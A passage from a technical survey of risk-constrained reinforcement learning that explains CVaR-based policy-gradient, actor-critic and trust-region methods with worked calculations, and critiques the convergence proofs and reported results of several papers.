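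Here C(s, a) is the random cost of one period, V(s) measures how much worse it is to be in s than in a typical state, and v is the VaR of the period cost. For a fixed v, this is an ordinary average-cost problem. But v depends on how often the policy visits each state, so changing the policy changes v and therefore the problem.

The algorithm learns from one continuous run with three coupled updates. After each period it raises v by a step size times 1 − ε if the cost exceeded v, and otherwise lowers v by the step size times ε. At ε = 0.05 these movements balance when the cost exceeds v in 5% of periods. The estimates of each action's value use this faster-changing v. The policy then moves a little towards the action with the best estimated value, because a sudden switch would abruptly change the distribution of costs.

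Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates of v and of the action values track their targets while the policy changes. Their guarantee for the policy is weaker. The policy converges to a locally optimal policy if it comes close enough to one late enough in training, and if one action is strictly best in each state. Xia and colleagues gave a global algorithm in 2023, but it requires the transition probabilities and cost distributions to be known. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, Wang and colleagues' method came closer on average to the best CVaR than a 2025 method by Rojas and Lee.

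These methods minimise the long-run CVaR or a combination of it with the mean, whereas the work on optimized certainty equivalents constrains the distribution of step costs. Both approaches assign a cluster of bad periods the same risk as an equal number of isolated ones. An operator who cares about clusters can divide the run into windows, such as days, and limit the static CVaR of each window's total cost. The policy then has to remember the cost so far within the window.

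## Training with policy gradients and actor-critic methods

The gradients of the Lagrangian are expectations, which an agent must estimate from a batch of episodes. It must also adjust the threshold η, the policy parameters θ and the multiplier λ together, while each depends on the other two. Chow and colleagues published two kinds of algorithm for this. One updates only after complete episodes, and the other updates after every step using a learned prediction of future cost. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) described earlier versions of both in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*.

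### One iteration of the trajectory-based algorithm

1. Run the current policy for N episodes. Record each episode's reward R, its cost return C and its score.
2. Update the threshold. Lower η by a step size times λ(1 − p/ε), where p is the share of the batch with C ≥ η. If p is larger than ε, the amount is negative and η rises.
3. Update the policy. Move θ by a step size times the batch average of score × [R − (λ/ε)(C − η)+].
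4. Update the multiplier. Raise λ by a step size times F − ℓ, where F is η plus the batch's average excess divided by ε.

All three formulas use the values of η, θ and λ from the start of the iteration, so the program can evaluate the formulas in any order. Chow and colleagues call the η update the fastest and the λ update the slowest because of their step sizes.

The algorithm also keeps each variable within a preset range. If λ settles at its upper bound, the constraint may still be violated, because the bound has stopped λ from rising further. The algorithm then doubles the bound and continues.

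### An update by hand

Suppose ten episodes have costs of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 14, with ε = 0.2, η = 8 and ℓ = 10.

Two of the ten episodes cost at least 8, a share of exactly ε = 0.2, so η stays at 8. These two episodes exceed η by 1 and 6, and the excess is 0 for the rest, so the average excess is 0.7. The CVaR estimate is 8 + 0.7/0.2 = 11.5, which is also the average of the two highest costs, 9 and 14. This is 1.5 above the limit, so with a step size of 0.01, λ rises by 0.015.

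In the policy update, the penalty on an episode is λ/0.2 times its excess, divided by the batch size of 10. The episode with cost 9 gets a weight of 0.5λ, and the one with cost 14 gets 3λ. The other eight episodes have no cost term.

The reward still counts in all ten episodes. If every episode earned a reward of 20 and λ = 1, the total weights would be 2 for each of the eight low-cost episodes, 1.5 for the episode that cost 9, and −1 for the one that cost 14. On average, only the differences between these weights matter, because a policy's scores average to zero over all the episodes it can produce. Relative to the batch average of 1.65, the weights are 0.35, −0.15 and −2.65, so both high-cost episodes become less likely, including the one whose original weight was positive.

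### Why η moves fastest and λ slowest

A threshold η that lags behind makes λ rise too fast, as with Policy B, and also weakens the policy's cost gradient. If η were still 12 in the same batch, only the episode that cost 14 would contribute to that gradient, and its weight would be λ instead of 3λ.

The problem gets worse if the policy has improved in the meantime. Suppose no episode's cost is now above 6, while η is still 12. Since no cost exceeds η, F equals η, and λ keeps rising although the policy is well within the limit of 10. For the same reason, the higher λ has no effect on the policy yet. It takes effect later, when η has come down, and the penalty is then needlessly large.

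The policy has to adapt faster than the multiplier λ. Otherwise λ keeps rising while the policy has barely begun to respond to earlier increases, and by the time the CVaR reaches the limit, λ is too large and the policy becomes too cautious.

The step sizes for each variable must sum to infinity, so that the variable can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The ratio of the λ step to the θ step must shrink to zero, and so must the ratio of the θ step to the η step. After enough iterations, the policy changes so slowly relative to η that the proof can treat the policy as fixed when analyzing η, and η as converged when analyzing the policy. The same holds for λ and the policy, with λ as the slower variable, so the proof can handle one variable at a time.

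The step sizes can take many iterations to reach the intended order. For the trajectory-based algorithm, Chow and Ghavamzadeh used step sizes at iteration i of 0.01/i^0.55 for η, 0.05/i^0.8 for θ and 0.1/i for λ. These satisfy the conditions, but at the first iteration the order is reversed, with the largest step for λ and the smallest for η. The θ step overtakes the λ step at iteration 32, and the η step overtakes the θ step only at iteration 625. The run lasted 1,000 iterations, and at the end the η step was only about 1.1 times the θ step. A variable's speed also depends on the scale of its gradient. But the η steps add up to only 0.48 over the whole run, so with λ near 1, a threshold that started too high could have fallen by at most about half a unit.

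### What the first theorem promises

Chow and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the policies of the trajectory-based algorithm converge to a locally optimal policy for the CVaR-constrained problem as the number of iterations goes to infinity. Apart from the conditions on step sizes, the theorem assumes:

- a finite number of states and actions, and bounded costs;
- a fixed maximum length that no episode exceeds under any policy;
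- action probabilities that change smoothly with θ;
- at least one policy that meets the limit with room to spare.

These conditions are mild for a simulated task, and a time limit satisfies the second. The guarantee is only local, though, and does not include a convergence rate. Chow and Ghavamzadeh wrote in 2014 that they knew of no convergence rates for algorithms with several time scales.

One step of the proof also looks doubtful because it treats the best threshold as a continuous function of the policy parameters. With finitely many states and actions and a maximum episode length, only finitely many cost returns are possible, so the VaR can change only by jumping from one to another. Policy B's VaR, for example, jumped from 50 to 0. The CVaR is continuous, so a proof based on it might fix this step, but the published argument does not cover policies at which the threshold jumps.

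### The actor-critic versions

In the trajectory-based algorithm, a single penalty at the end of an episode multiplies the scores of all its steps, including those that had nothing to do with the cost. Over long episodes, this makes the gradient estimate very noisy. An actor-critic algorithm also learns a critic, a function that predicts the total the agent will still collect from its current state. The policy, or actor, then learns from how much better or worse each step turned out than the critic predicted.

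For CVaR, the critic takes as input the state extended with the remaining budget, and its prediction includes the terminal penalty of λ/ε per unit over budget. At the starting state with budget η, the critic therefore estimates E[R] − (λ/ε)E[(C − η)+], the part of the Lagrangian that depends on the policy.

Chow and colleagues use a linear critic: a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and the budget. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error,

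δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state).

The critic's weights move in proportion to δ, and θ moves in proportion to δ × ∇ log π(a|s). Suppose λ/ε = 2, there is no discounting, and the robot has a budget of 2 left in a state the critic values at −1. Its last action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 6, so it ends 4 over budget and incurs a penalty of 2 × 4 = 8. Then δ = −8 − (−1) = −7, and the update makes that action less likely in that state. The penalty affects the probabilities of earlier actions only as the critic learns lower values for the states that followed them.

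The threshold η is harder to update after every step, because whether an episode's cost reaches η is known only when the episode ends. The two versions of the algorithm handle this differently.

The first uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates a slope from two nearby points. Because the budget starts at η, the agent can read the critic's value at starting budgets of η + Δ and η − Δ and divide the difference by 2Δ. It then moves η by a step size times (slope − λ). This requires no extra episodes but relies heavily on the critic. At the right η and λ = 0.1, the slope is 0.1. If the critic is off by up to 0.1 at each point and Δ is 0.05, the estimated slope can be off by 2, twenty times the true slope.

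The second version, which Chow and colleagues call semi-trajectory-based, updates η only at the end of each episode. If the cost reached η, it raises η by the step size times λ(1/ε − 1). Otherwise, it lowers η by the step size times λ. At ε = 0.05, an upward move is 19 times as large as a downward one. This method doesn't need a slope from the critic, but η occasionally makes large jumps.

Chow and Ghavamzadeh also tried a second critic that predicts only the overrun divided by ε, without λ. Adding η − ℓ to this critic's value at the initial state gives an estimate, available at every step, of the constraint violation. The 2018 paper omits this variant because a second approximation adds error and slows convergence.

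### A sampling assumption that practice does not meet

The convergence theorem for the actor-critic algorithms has the same conclusion as the first one but needs two much stronger assumptions.

The convergence proof assumes that the critic's error shrinks to zero during training and, in the SPSA version, that it shrinks faster than Δ. A linear critic with fixed features usually does not satisfy this assumption. Without it, the proof shows only that, for a fixed λ, the policy converges to a point where the approximate gradient is zero, which need not be a local or global optimum.

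The theorem also requires the agent to sample states and actions from the discounted occupation measure, which gives a visit at step t a weight proportional to γᵗ. If the agent simply runs its policy, all steps get equal weight, although at γ = 0.95 step 20 should count for only 36% as much as the first step. Stopping with probability 0.05 after every step and restarting would give the correct samples, but only 36% of runs would then reach a penalty that comes after 20 steps. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, point out that all discounted actor-critic methods of this type share it, and leave a proof for ordinary sampling to future work.

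This can make the constraint much stricter than the one the designer wrote down. At every step, the update moves λ by η − ℓ times a step size, and at the terminal state it adds the overrun divided by ε(1 − γ). If the agent follows its policy through a 20-step episode at γ = 0.95, the first term is added 21 times. The second is added once, but dividing by 1 − γ multiplies it by 20, and the overrun is already 2.79 times the excess C − η because the budget update divides by γ at every step. The total is 21(η − ℓ) + 55.8 × (C − η)+/ε, so on average λ stops rising only when η plus about 2.7 times the average excess divided by ε equals ℓ. The semi-trajectory version from 2014 avoids this by updating λ once per episode with the correctly discounted excess.

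### The optimal stopping experiment

In the main experiment, a buyer can accept the current price or wait, for up to 20 steps, under a CVaR limit of 3 at ε = 0.05. The price starts at 1 and at each step doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. Each step of waiting costs 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. The trajectory-based runs used 500,000 episodes per iteration, and Chow and colleagues tested every final policy on 10,000 new episodes. They also trained policies under a chance constraint, which allows the cost to reach 3 in at most 5% of episodes.

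| Algorithm | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, SPSA | 1.326 | 1.283 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint, semi-trajectory | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |
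| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

All three CVaR-constrained policies are within the limit and both unconstrained ones exceed it, so the algorithms reduce tail risk. The chance-constrained policy in the last row has a VaR well below 3, but its worst 5% of episodes average 4.006, which a chance constraint does not prevent.

The other numbers are less trustworthy, because they do not fit the problem as printed. The paper sets the purchase cost to the larger of the price and 5. A buyer who waits n steps would then pay at least 2 + 3 × 0.95ⁿ in total, which is about 3.08 even after 20 steps, so no policy could meet the limit. The paper calls 5 a maximum, so the smaller of the two was probably intended. In that case, buying at once costs 1 in every episode. This policy has a lower mean than all seven trained policies, and its CVaR of 1 is far below the limit.

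The 2014 experiment has a similar problem. The price rises by half with probability 0.65 or falls by a fifth, with no cap. The expected price therefore grows by a factor of 1.255 per step, or 1.19 after discounting. Waiting always raises the expected discounted price, so no rule for when to buy can average less than 1. Chow and Ghavamzadeh report a mean of 0.878 for their unconstrained policy gradient, which is too far below 1 to be due to chance over 1,000 test episodes. With ε = 0.1 and a limit of 1.9, their constrained version had a mean of 1.113 and a CVaR of 1.762. For the actor-critic methods, with a limit of 2.5, the constraint lowered the CVaR from 2.648 to about 2.39 and barely changed the mean.

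The semi-trajectory policy's row in the 2018 table is also internally inconsistent. If 95% of the policy's episodes cost at most 1.290 and the rest average 2.208, the mean can't exceed 1.336, but the table gives 1.343. With that mean and a VaR of 1.290, the CVaR must be at least 1.290 + 0.053/0.05 = 2.35. This bound is still within the limit, so the error is small, but someone reproducing the result should not expect to match the printed digits.

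### Why the constraint ends up slack

Chow and colleagues attribute the slack to local optimality. In support, they cite two earlier papers on constrained reinforcement learning whose solutions also satisfied their constraints loosely.

At a saddle point of the Lagrangian, λ must be 0 if the constraint has slack. So if training converged as the theorem describes, the cautious policy is a local optimum of the plain average cost, and the constraint's only effect was to steer training there. Otherwise, λ was still positive when training stopped and was falling too slowly to affect the policy. The final value of λ would distinguish these two cases, but the results table doesn't include it.

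The first case can easily happen with this policy class. The policies choose between buying and waiting using a softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. If a high λ early in training pushes one probability close to 1, the agent rarely tries the other action, and the gradient that could make that action more likely again nearly vanishes. The standard deviation of the cautious policy's cost was only 0.060, which would fit a nearly deterministic policy.

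The actor-critic versions must have found cheaper policies because of their training method or features, not because of any memory of the cost so far. Every policy sees the time step, which already determines that cost because the buyer pays only fixed waiting costs until the purchase.

### Combining the two policies

Chow and colleagues suggest using up the slack with "a linear combination" of the cautious and the unconstrained policy. If that means picking one of the two at random at the start of each episode, the unconstrained policy can run in at most about 41% of episodes, as calculated earlier.

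A designer who chose exactly those odds would probably break the limit. The worst 5% of the unconstrained policy's episodes make up 2.03% of the mixture's episodes and average 4.464. Another 2.97% are needed to fill the tail. If they all come from the cautious policy at a cost of 2, the CVaR is 3.0. But the unconstrained policy's next-worst episodes could cost as much as 4.005, and then the CVaR is

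(0.0203 × 4.464 + 0.0297 × 4.005) / 0.05 ≈ 4.19.

The mixture meets the limit only if almost none of the unconstrained policy's costs lie between 2 and 4. The designer would have to find the right odds by testing.

Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in each state is a different procedure and has no guarantee. If one policy always buys at once and the other always waits until the end, their average buys with probability 0.5 at every step. It often buys at the second or third step, which neither policy would do, so its cost distribution is not a mixture of theirs. Training again from several starting points and comparing the results with a simple rule, such as buying at once, would be a better use of effort.

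### The advertising experiment

The second experiment uses a simulator that Adobe trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. On each of 15 visits, the agent sees 31 numbers that describe a visitor and picks one of four classes of advertisement. A click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.98. The agent maximises expected clicks, subject to a constraint meant to guarantee an average of at least 0.12 discounted clicks from the worst 5% of visitors. Each iteration of the trajectory-based algorithm used a million simulated visitors.

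| Algorithm | Mean clicks | Reported VaR | Reported CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 0.396 | 1.000 | 0.037 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 0.287 | 1.795 | 0.126 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 0.581 | 0 | 0 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint | 0.253 | 1.890 | 0.137 |

The last column cannot be the average over the worst 5% of visitors. A click is worth at least 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.754, its value on the last visit, so a mean of 0.581 implies that at most 77% of visitors ever click. At least 23% of visitors therefore have a return of 0 under each of the four policies, and the worst 5% average 0. If the constraint applied to that average, every policy in the table would violate it.

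The numbers make sense as averages over the lowest 95% of visitors, with the VaR as the 95th percentile. They reflect a confusion between a tail fraction and a confidence level, since the paper gives α = 0.05 as the confidence level and its formula divides by 1 − α.

On that reading, the constraint covers everyone except the most active 5%, and both constrained policies meet it. The unconstrained actor-critic policy got all its clicks from at most 5% of visitors, who averaged about 11.6 discounted clicks each out of a possible 13.1. The constraint spread clicks over more people and lowered the mean by 28% for the policy gradient method and 56% for the actor-critic method. The algorithm did cause these changes, but they do not support the paper's claim to have set a lower bound on "worst-case revenue".

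## Training neural-network policies: PPO and trust-region versions

The trajectory-based algorithm discards its episodes after one update, so it needs many of them. A neural network may need thousands of updates, so a designer will want to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the batch comes from an outdated policy, and the estimates of reward and tail cost become less accurate.

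### Reusing a batch of episodes

The agent can correct for the change of policy by reweighting. If the old policy chose action a in state s, the ratio

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

measures how much more often the new policy would choose it. The correct weight for a whole episode is the product of its ratios. Over 1,000 steps, ratios of only 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, so a single episode could swamp the batch.

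Practical methods reweight one step at a time. They maximize a surrogate, the batch average of r × A, where r is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, and the advantage A is the amount by which the action's expected total exceeds the old policy's average in that state. The surrogate's gradient is correct at the old policy, but its states come from the old policy, so it becomes less accurate as the new policy moves away.

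Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses clipping to limit how far an update moves the policy. Let A be a step's advantage and r the probability of its action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With a clip width of 0.2, a step with a positive advantage contributes the smaller of rA and 1.2A, so making the action more than 20% more likely does not increase the objective further. A step with a negative advantage contributes the smaller of rA and 0.8A. Trust-region methods instead cap the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two policies' action probabilities are, at a small number δ.

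Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and co-authors published in 2017, adds a limit on the average cost. Each update, as *CSPO* (2026) sets it out, solves a small approximate problem. Let x be the change in the policy's parameters, g and a the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, c the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit, and H the curvature of the KL divergence. Then CPO maximises g·x subject to

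c + a·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ.

According to *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), this approach has a worst-case bound on violations even during training, but the bound in the CPO paper is weak. After an update, the cost can exceed the limit by up to √(2δ) × γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest average cost advantage in any state, and at δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 that factor is about 1,400. In the experiments of *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit through much of training. In *BCPPO* (2026), 18 of the 175 final policies met the limit on mean cost but had a CVaR above it.

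A CVaR constraint can use the same methods, because for a fixed threshold η, F(η) is an expectation. But dividing the average excess by ε magnifies any error in it. At ε = 0.05, an error of 1 in the average excess becomes an error of 20 in the CVaR.

### CPPO and its robustness bound

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines PPO with a CVaR constraint in an algorithm called CPPO. The constraint sets a minimum for the average reward of the worst fraction ε of episodes. This is equivalent to setting C = −R, so there is no separate cost.

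Their motive is robustness. Let V(s) be the reward the agent expects to collect from state s onwards, and let the value function range be the gap between the highest and lowest V. Suppose a disturbance, such as a heavier robot body, moves a probability of at most D from some next states to others at each step. At worst it moves that probability from the best state to the worst, which loses D times the range. Adding up the discounted steps gives

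loss in expected reward ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × D × range.

Ying and colleagues prove a bound twice this size, and a similar one for noise in the agent's observations. At γ = 0.99, even D = 0.01 allows a loss of almost the whole range, so the bound shows why the range matters but does not predict how large the loss from a disturbance will be.

Narrowing the range of state values without lowering the best value requires raising the worst. Ying and colleagues consider the single worst state too pessimistic a target and too hard to estimate, so they replace its value with the average value over the worst fraction ε of starting states. They then replace that average with the average return over the worst fraction ε of episodes, which the agent can calculate from complete episodes. The second average is never higher than the first, so a floor on the second is also a floor on the first. This floor does not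 extend to the worst state, which the agent may rarely reach, so the robustness theorem does not carry over to the constraint that CPPO trains on.

A small range isn't always a good sign either. The plain policy gradient and a neural-network version of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm lost little reward under disturbances, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the methods' small ranges. But these policies earned little reward to begin with. On the simulated Ant robot, the neural-network version scored 7, while CPPO scored 3,515.

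Each CPPO iteration runs N episodes and updates η and λ as in the trajectory-based algorithm. The policy update combines the gradient of PPO's clipped surrogate for the reward with the ordinary, unclipped score gradient for the tail penalty. The formula in the paper's main text is correct, but the pseudocode in the appendix gives the reward surrogate the wrong sign, so copying it would train the agent to reduce its reward.

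CPPO also moves the floor during training. After each batch, it sets the floor to the average return of the worst K of the N episodes, where K/N is larger than ε. With 100 episodes, ε = 0.05 and K = 10, the worst five episodes must average at least as high a return as the previous batch's worst ten. A policy that has stopped improving will usually fail this test, and λ then keeps rising. The constraint pushes the worst returns up, but the final policy need not meet a limit the user chose in advance.

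Ying and colleagues bound how much the constraint can reduce reward. If J is the best average reward without a constraint and M is the highest possible return, the best policy that satisfies the constraint earns at least (J − (1 − ε)M)/ε. With J = 3,000, M = 4,000 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is −6,000, which is too low to be useful.

Across ten trained policies per method on each task, CPPO had a higher mean reward than PPO on all five simulated robots. The gap was clear only on Swimmer (182.5 against 122.0). On the other four, it was small relative to the spread between runs. On Ant, for example, CPPO scored 3,515 ± 247 and PPO scored 3,372 ± 301. The main tests with altered body mass and noisy observations also compare average reward, so they don't show whether the worst episodes improved.

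### Estimating the tail from a mean and a variance

CPPO is on-policy, so it learns only from episodes of the current policy. Off-policy methods store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them many times. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy method that also rewards the policy for staying random. Yang and three co-authors added a CVaR constraint to SAC in 2021 and called the method worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC).

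A replay buffer holds single steps from many old policies, so WCSAC can't sort recent episodes by cost. Its critics instead learn the mean Q and the variance V of the future cost after each action, and treat the distribution as Gaussian. The average of a standard normal variable over its worst fraction ε is φ(z)/ε, where φ is the normal density and z is the point that the variable exceeds with probability ε. So

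CVaR = Q + (φ(z)/ε) × √V.

The multiplier φ(z)/ε is 1.75 at ε = 0.1, 2.06 at ε = 0.05 and 2.67 at ε = 0.01. The formula in *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, has the normal distribution function Φ where its inverse belongs. Used as printed, it would raise the multiplier at ε = 0.05 to about 7 and make the agent far too cautious.

Learning the variance needs only one more recursion. If Z is the cost from this step on and Z′ the cost from the next step on, then

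E[Z²] = E[c² + 2γcZ′ + γ²(Z′)²],

and subtracting Q² gives V. The actor then maximises its predicted reward minus λ times the CVaR estimate, plus the bonus for randomness.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already used a Gaussian critic, because the agent must compute CVaR for every stored step in every update and a closed formula makes that quick. The paper justifies the Gaussian's thin tail by arguing that a collision bounds the loss. Policy B's cost is also bounded, at 300, but the formula gives it a CVaR of 100 when the true value is 150.

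WCSAC has two other weaknesses, unrelated to the shape of the distribution. Like the distributional algorithms described earlier, it restarts the tail fraction at every step, so it does not limit the CVaR of the episode. Also, λ depends on the critic's estimate. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* points out that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak and the policy violates the constraint. This criticism also applies to the 2023 version of WCSAC, which replaced the Gaussian with a network that learns quantiles.

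*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) found that its method had similar costs to WCSAC and higher rewards in most of the environments it tested. But it ran WCSAC at a tail fraction of 0.9, the setting where WCSAC performed best. The multiplier there is only about 0.2, so this is close to a comparison of mean constraints.

### Trust-region CVaR

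Kim and Oh used the Gaussian formula in a trust-region method called TRC. Because the mean and mean square of the cost return are expectations, TRC uses a surrogate for each and combines them to estimate the CVaR of a new policy. According to *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, TRC derives a differentiable upper bound on CVaR and achieved near-zero violations, but it needs many samples because it is on-policy.

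*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) makes the method off-policy so that it needs fewer samples. A replay buffer contains steps from states that the current policy may no longer visit, so a surrogate built directly on them is biased. Kim and Oh changed the surrogates to reduce this bias, and they adapt the KL limit to keep the policy close to the data in the buffer. If no update inside the trust region meets the constraint, the algorithm uses a fallback update. Kim and Oh report that, in their own simulated and real-world tests, it met its constraints within a few steps. The bound on CVaR is reliable only to the extent that the Gaussian assumption behind it holds.

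A later trust-region method, *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023), learns the quantiles of the cost but uses them only to calculate the mean and mean square. This improves the estimates of those two numbers but discards any other information the quantiles contain about the tail.

### CVaR-CPO

*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the Gaussian assumption by combining a trust region with the cost-so-far state. Once the state includes the remaining budget, the expected excess over η is an ordinary expected cost, so the theory for comparing two nearby policies applies. Zhang and colleagues bound the difference in CVaR-related performance between two policies, then use the Lagrangian method to derive the best update within the trust region.

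The critic predicts quantiles of the cost, which give the expected excess over the budget without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. For example, if the remaining budget is 20 and the critic predicts five equally likely remaining costs of 0, 0, 10, 30 and 60, only the last two exceed the budget, by 10 and 40, so the expected excess is 50 / 5 = 10. A plain quantile network can wrongly place its 90% quantile below its 80% quantile, so CVaR-CPO uses a network whose quantiles cannot cross.

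Zhang and colleagues report that CVaR-CPO's policies satisfy the constraints and perform comparably to most other safe methods. Like TRC's first version, CVaR-CPO is on-policy. Of the methods here, it comes closest to the static CVaR constraint that a designer specifies, because the policy takes its budget as an input.

A quantile critic helps less if it only sets λ. *Residual Whole-Body Control for Contact-Aware Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Phase-Conditioned Motion Priors* trains a humanoid controller in which λ rises and falls with the average of the critic's upper quantiles, but the actor's gradient follows the expected cost. An action that adds 1 to the cost of every episode therefore gets the same penalty as one that adds 20 to the cost of one episode in twenty. At ε = 0.05, the first raises the CVaR by 1 and the second can raise it by 20.

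### A quadruped trained at several risk levels

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Yuanhong Zeng and Anushri Dixit trained a walking robot under CPPO's constraint, with several changes to the method. They found unmodified CPPO unstable and slower to converge.

The first change is to clip the tail penalty as well as the reward surrogate. The published formula multiplies an episode's shortfall by the smaller of the probability ratio r and 1 plus the clip width, which is the wrong bound for a penalty. With a width of 0.2, the penalty stops discouraging a bad action once the action has become 20% likelier, and nothing stops the penalty from lowering a bad action's probability too far. PPO's rule, applied to a penalty, takes the larger of r and 0.8. The code may differ from the formula, but anyone reproducing the method should use PPO's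 version.

The second change allows learning from short pieces of episodes by adding up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and using the critic's prediction for the rest. This suits thousands of simulators running in parallel, but the critic predicts an average, so the estimate leaves out any risk beyond the cut-off. If 5% of robots fall later and nothing in the state gives a warning, every piece gets the same estimated return and the estimated CVaR equals the mean.

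Zeng and Dixit also cap λ and update the floor to 0.3 times the current VaR of the return plus 0.7 times the old floor. The average return of the worst episodes never exceeds the VaR, so when the policy stops improving, that average is usually below the floor and λ climbs to its cap. From then on, the method penalizes the tail with a fixed weight.

Zeng and Dixit trained policies at tail fractions of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with PPO for comparison, and tested them in eight simulated conditions absent from training. With a drifting velocity sensor or delayed commands, the 0.05 policy had almost twice PPO's mean and CVaR. Small tail fractions also did best on rough ground and under random pushes. The 0.25 policy did best with altered friction or jittery observations. PPO did best with altered motor gain and on a slope, the two conditions they describe as closest to training.

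They then ran three of the policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot:

| Policy | Success, ramp | Success, grass | Reward per second: flat | Ramp | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| ε = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| PPO | 30% | 55% | 1.35 | 1.18 | 1.09 |

The paper reports 15 trials per cell, but most of these percentages can't come from 15 trials, though they would fit 20. Either way, 15 percentage points is only two or three trials. The gaps between PPO and the better CVaR policy on each terrain are more convincing, at 40 points on the ramp and 30 on grass.

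The most cautious policy wasn't the safest on the ramp, where it failed to climb in 30% of trials. When commanded to go forward at full speed, it sometimes stood still, both on the ramp and with a foot caught in the grass. Part of its success on grass may therefore come from standing still, which makes a fall less likely.

Because no single risk level was best everywhere, Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among the three policies by trial and error. Within about two minutes, it settled on PPO on flat ground and the 0.25 policy on the ramp. Because the robot chose by reward, it ruled out the 0.05 policy on grass, even though that policy fell least. They list this as a limitation.

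### Choosing a method and recognising failures

The designer usually chooses first between on-policy and off-policy data. Zeng and Dixit ran 2,048 simulated robots for 30,000 steps each, about 61 million steps in total, in 15 minutes on one workstation. At 50 decisions per second, one real robot would have to walk continuously for about two weeks to collect the same amount of data. With a fast simulator, on-policy training is simple and lets the designer sort complete episodes by cost. If no fast simulator is available, an off-policy method is worth the extra error.

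| Method | Data | Estimate of the tail | Guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO (Ying and colleagues) | On-policy | Complete episodes | None; the limit moves |
| WCSAC | Off-policy | Gaussian, from critics | None |
| TRC, first version | On-policy | Gaussian | Bound on CVaR, if costs are Gaussian |
| TRC, off-policy (Kim and Oh) | Off-policy | Gaussian | Approximate, near the buffer's data |
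| CVaR-CPO (Zhang and colleagues) | On-policy | Learned quantiles, cost-so-far state | Bound for an exact update, weakened by approximation |
| Quadruped method (Zeng and Dixit) | On-policy | Partial episodes plus a critic | None; λ has a cap and the limit moves |

Estimating tail risk from complete episodes or learned quantiles is a better choice than using a Gaussian when costs are usually zero and occasionally large. Enforcing a fixed limit requires removing the moving floor from CPPO and the quadruped method.

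The cost and λ can oscillate, with λ peaking after the cost, usually because λ changes too fast for the policy to keep up. Smaller steps for λ, faster steps for η and a cap on λ all help. The scale of the reward also matters. Tetteh and Fleming, who found a reactive λ unstable in one test, fixed λ at about 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation tasks and 20 to 30 for running tasks, whose rewards are far larger. *Task-Oriented Cross-System Design for Timely and Accurate Modeling in the Metaverse* (2023) does not use λ. It updates the threshold several times, then takes a reward step if the estimated CVaR is within the limit and a cost-reducing step if it is not.

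The first policy may be so far above the cost limit that no allowed step reaches it. In CPO's approximate problem, a step can lower the cost by at most √(2δ × a·H⁻¹a), so there is no solution if c, the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, is larger than this. The usual fallback is to ignore the reward and take the step that lowers the cost most. Another option is to begin with a looser limit. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, trained a first policy with a limit of 28 and then improved it under a limit of 18, by imitating its good episodes and avoiding its bad ones. They warn that their method fails if the first policy rarely produces an episode within the limit.

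A policy can learn to stop acting, in which case the reward falls towards zero and stays there while λ is high. If moving is risky and standing still is not, standing still satisfies the constraint, and an agent that no longer moves collects no evidence that careful movement would be safe. A plot of the cost alone makes this look like success, so the reward should be plotted too. Retraining with a larger tail fraction is a sensible first remedy, as the quadruped's 0.25 policy suggests. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, the reward collapsed and the tail still violated the limit, so inaction does not prove that a policy is safe.

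## Why estimates from tail samples are noisy

With 1,000 episodes in a batch and ε = 0.01, the estimate of how to change the policy to lower its CVaR comes from only the ten episodes with the highest costs. The other 990 receive no penalty, however much their costs differ. Small tails make training unreliable in several ways, and each shows up differently in the training logs.

### How the variance depends on ε and N

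For a fixed threshold η, the gradient of the CVaR is

g = E[ s × (C − η)+ ] / ε,

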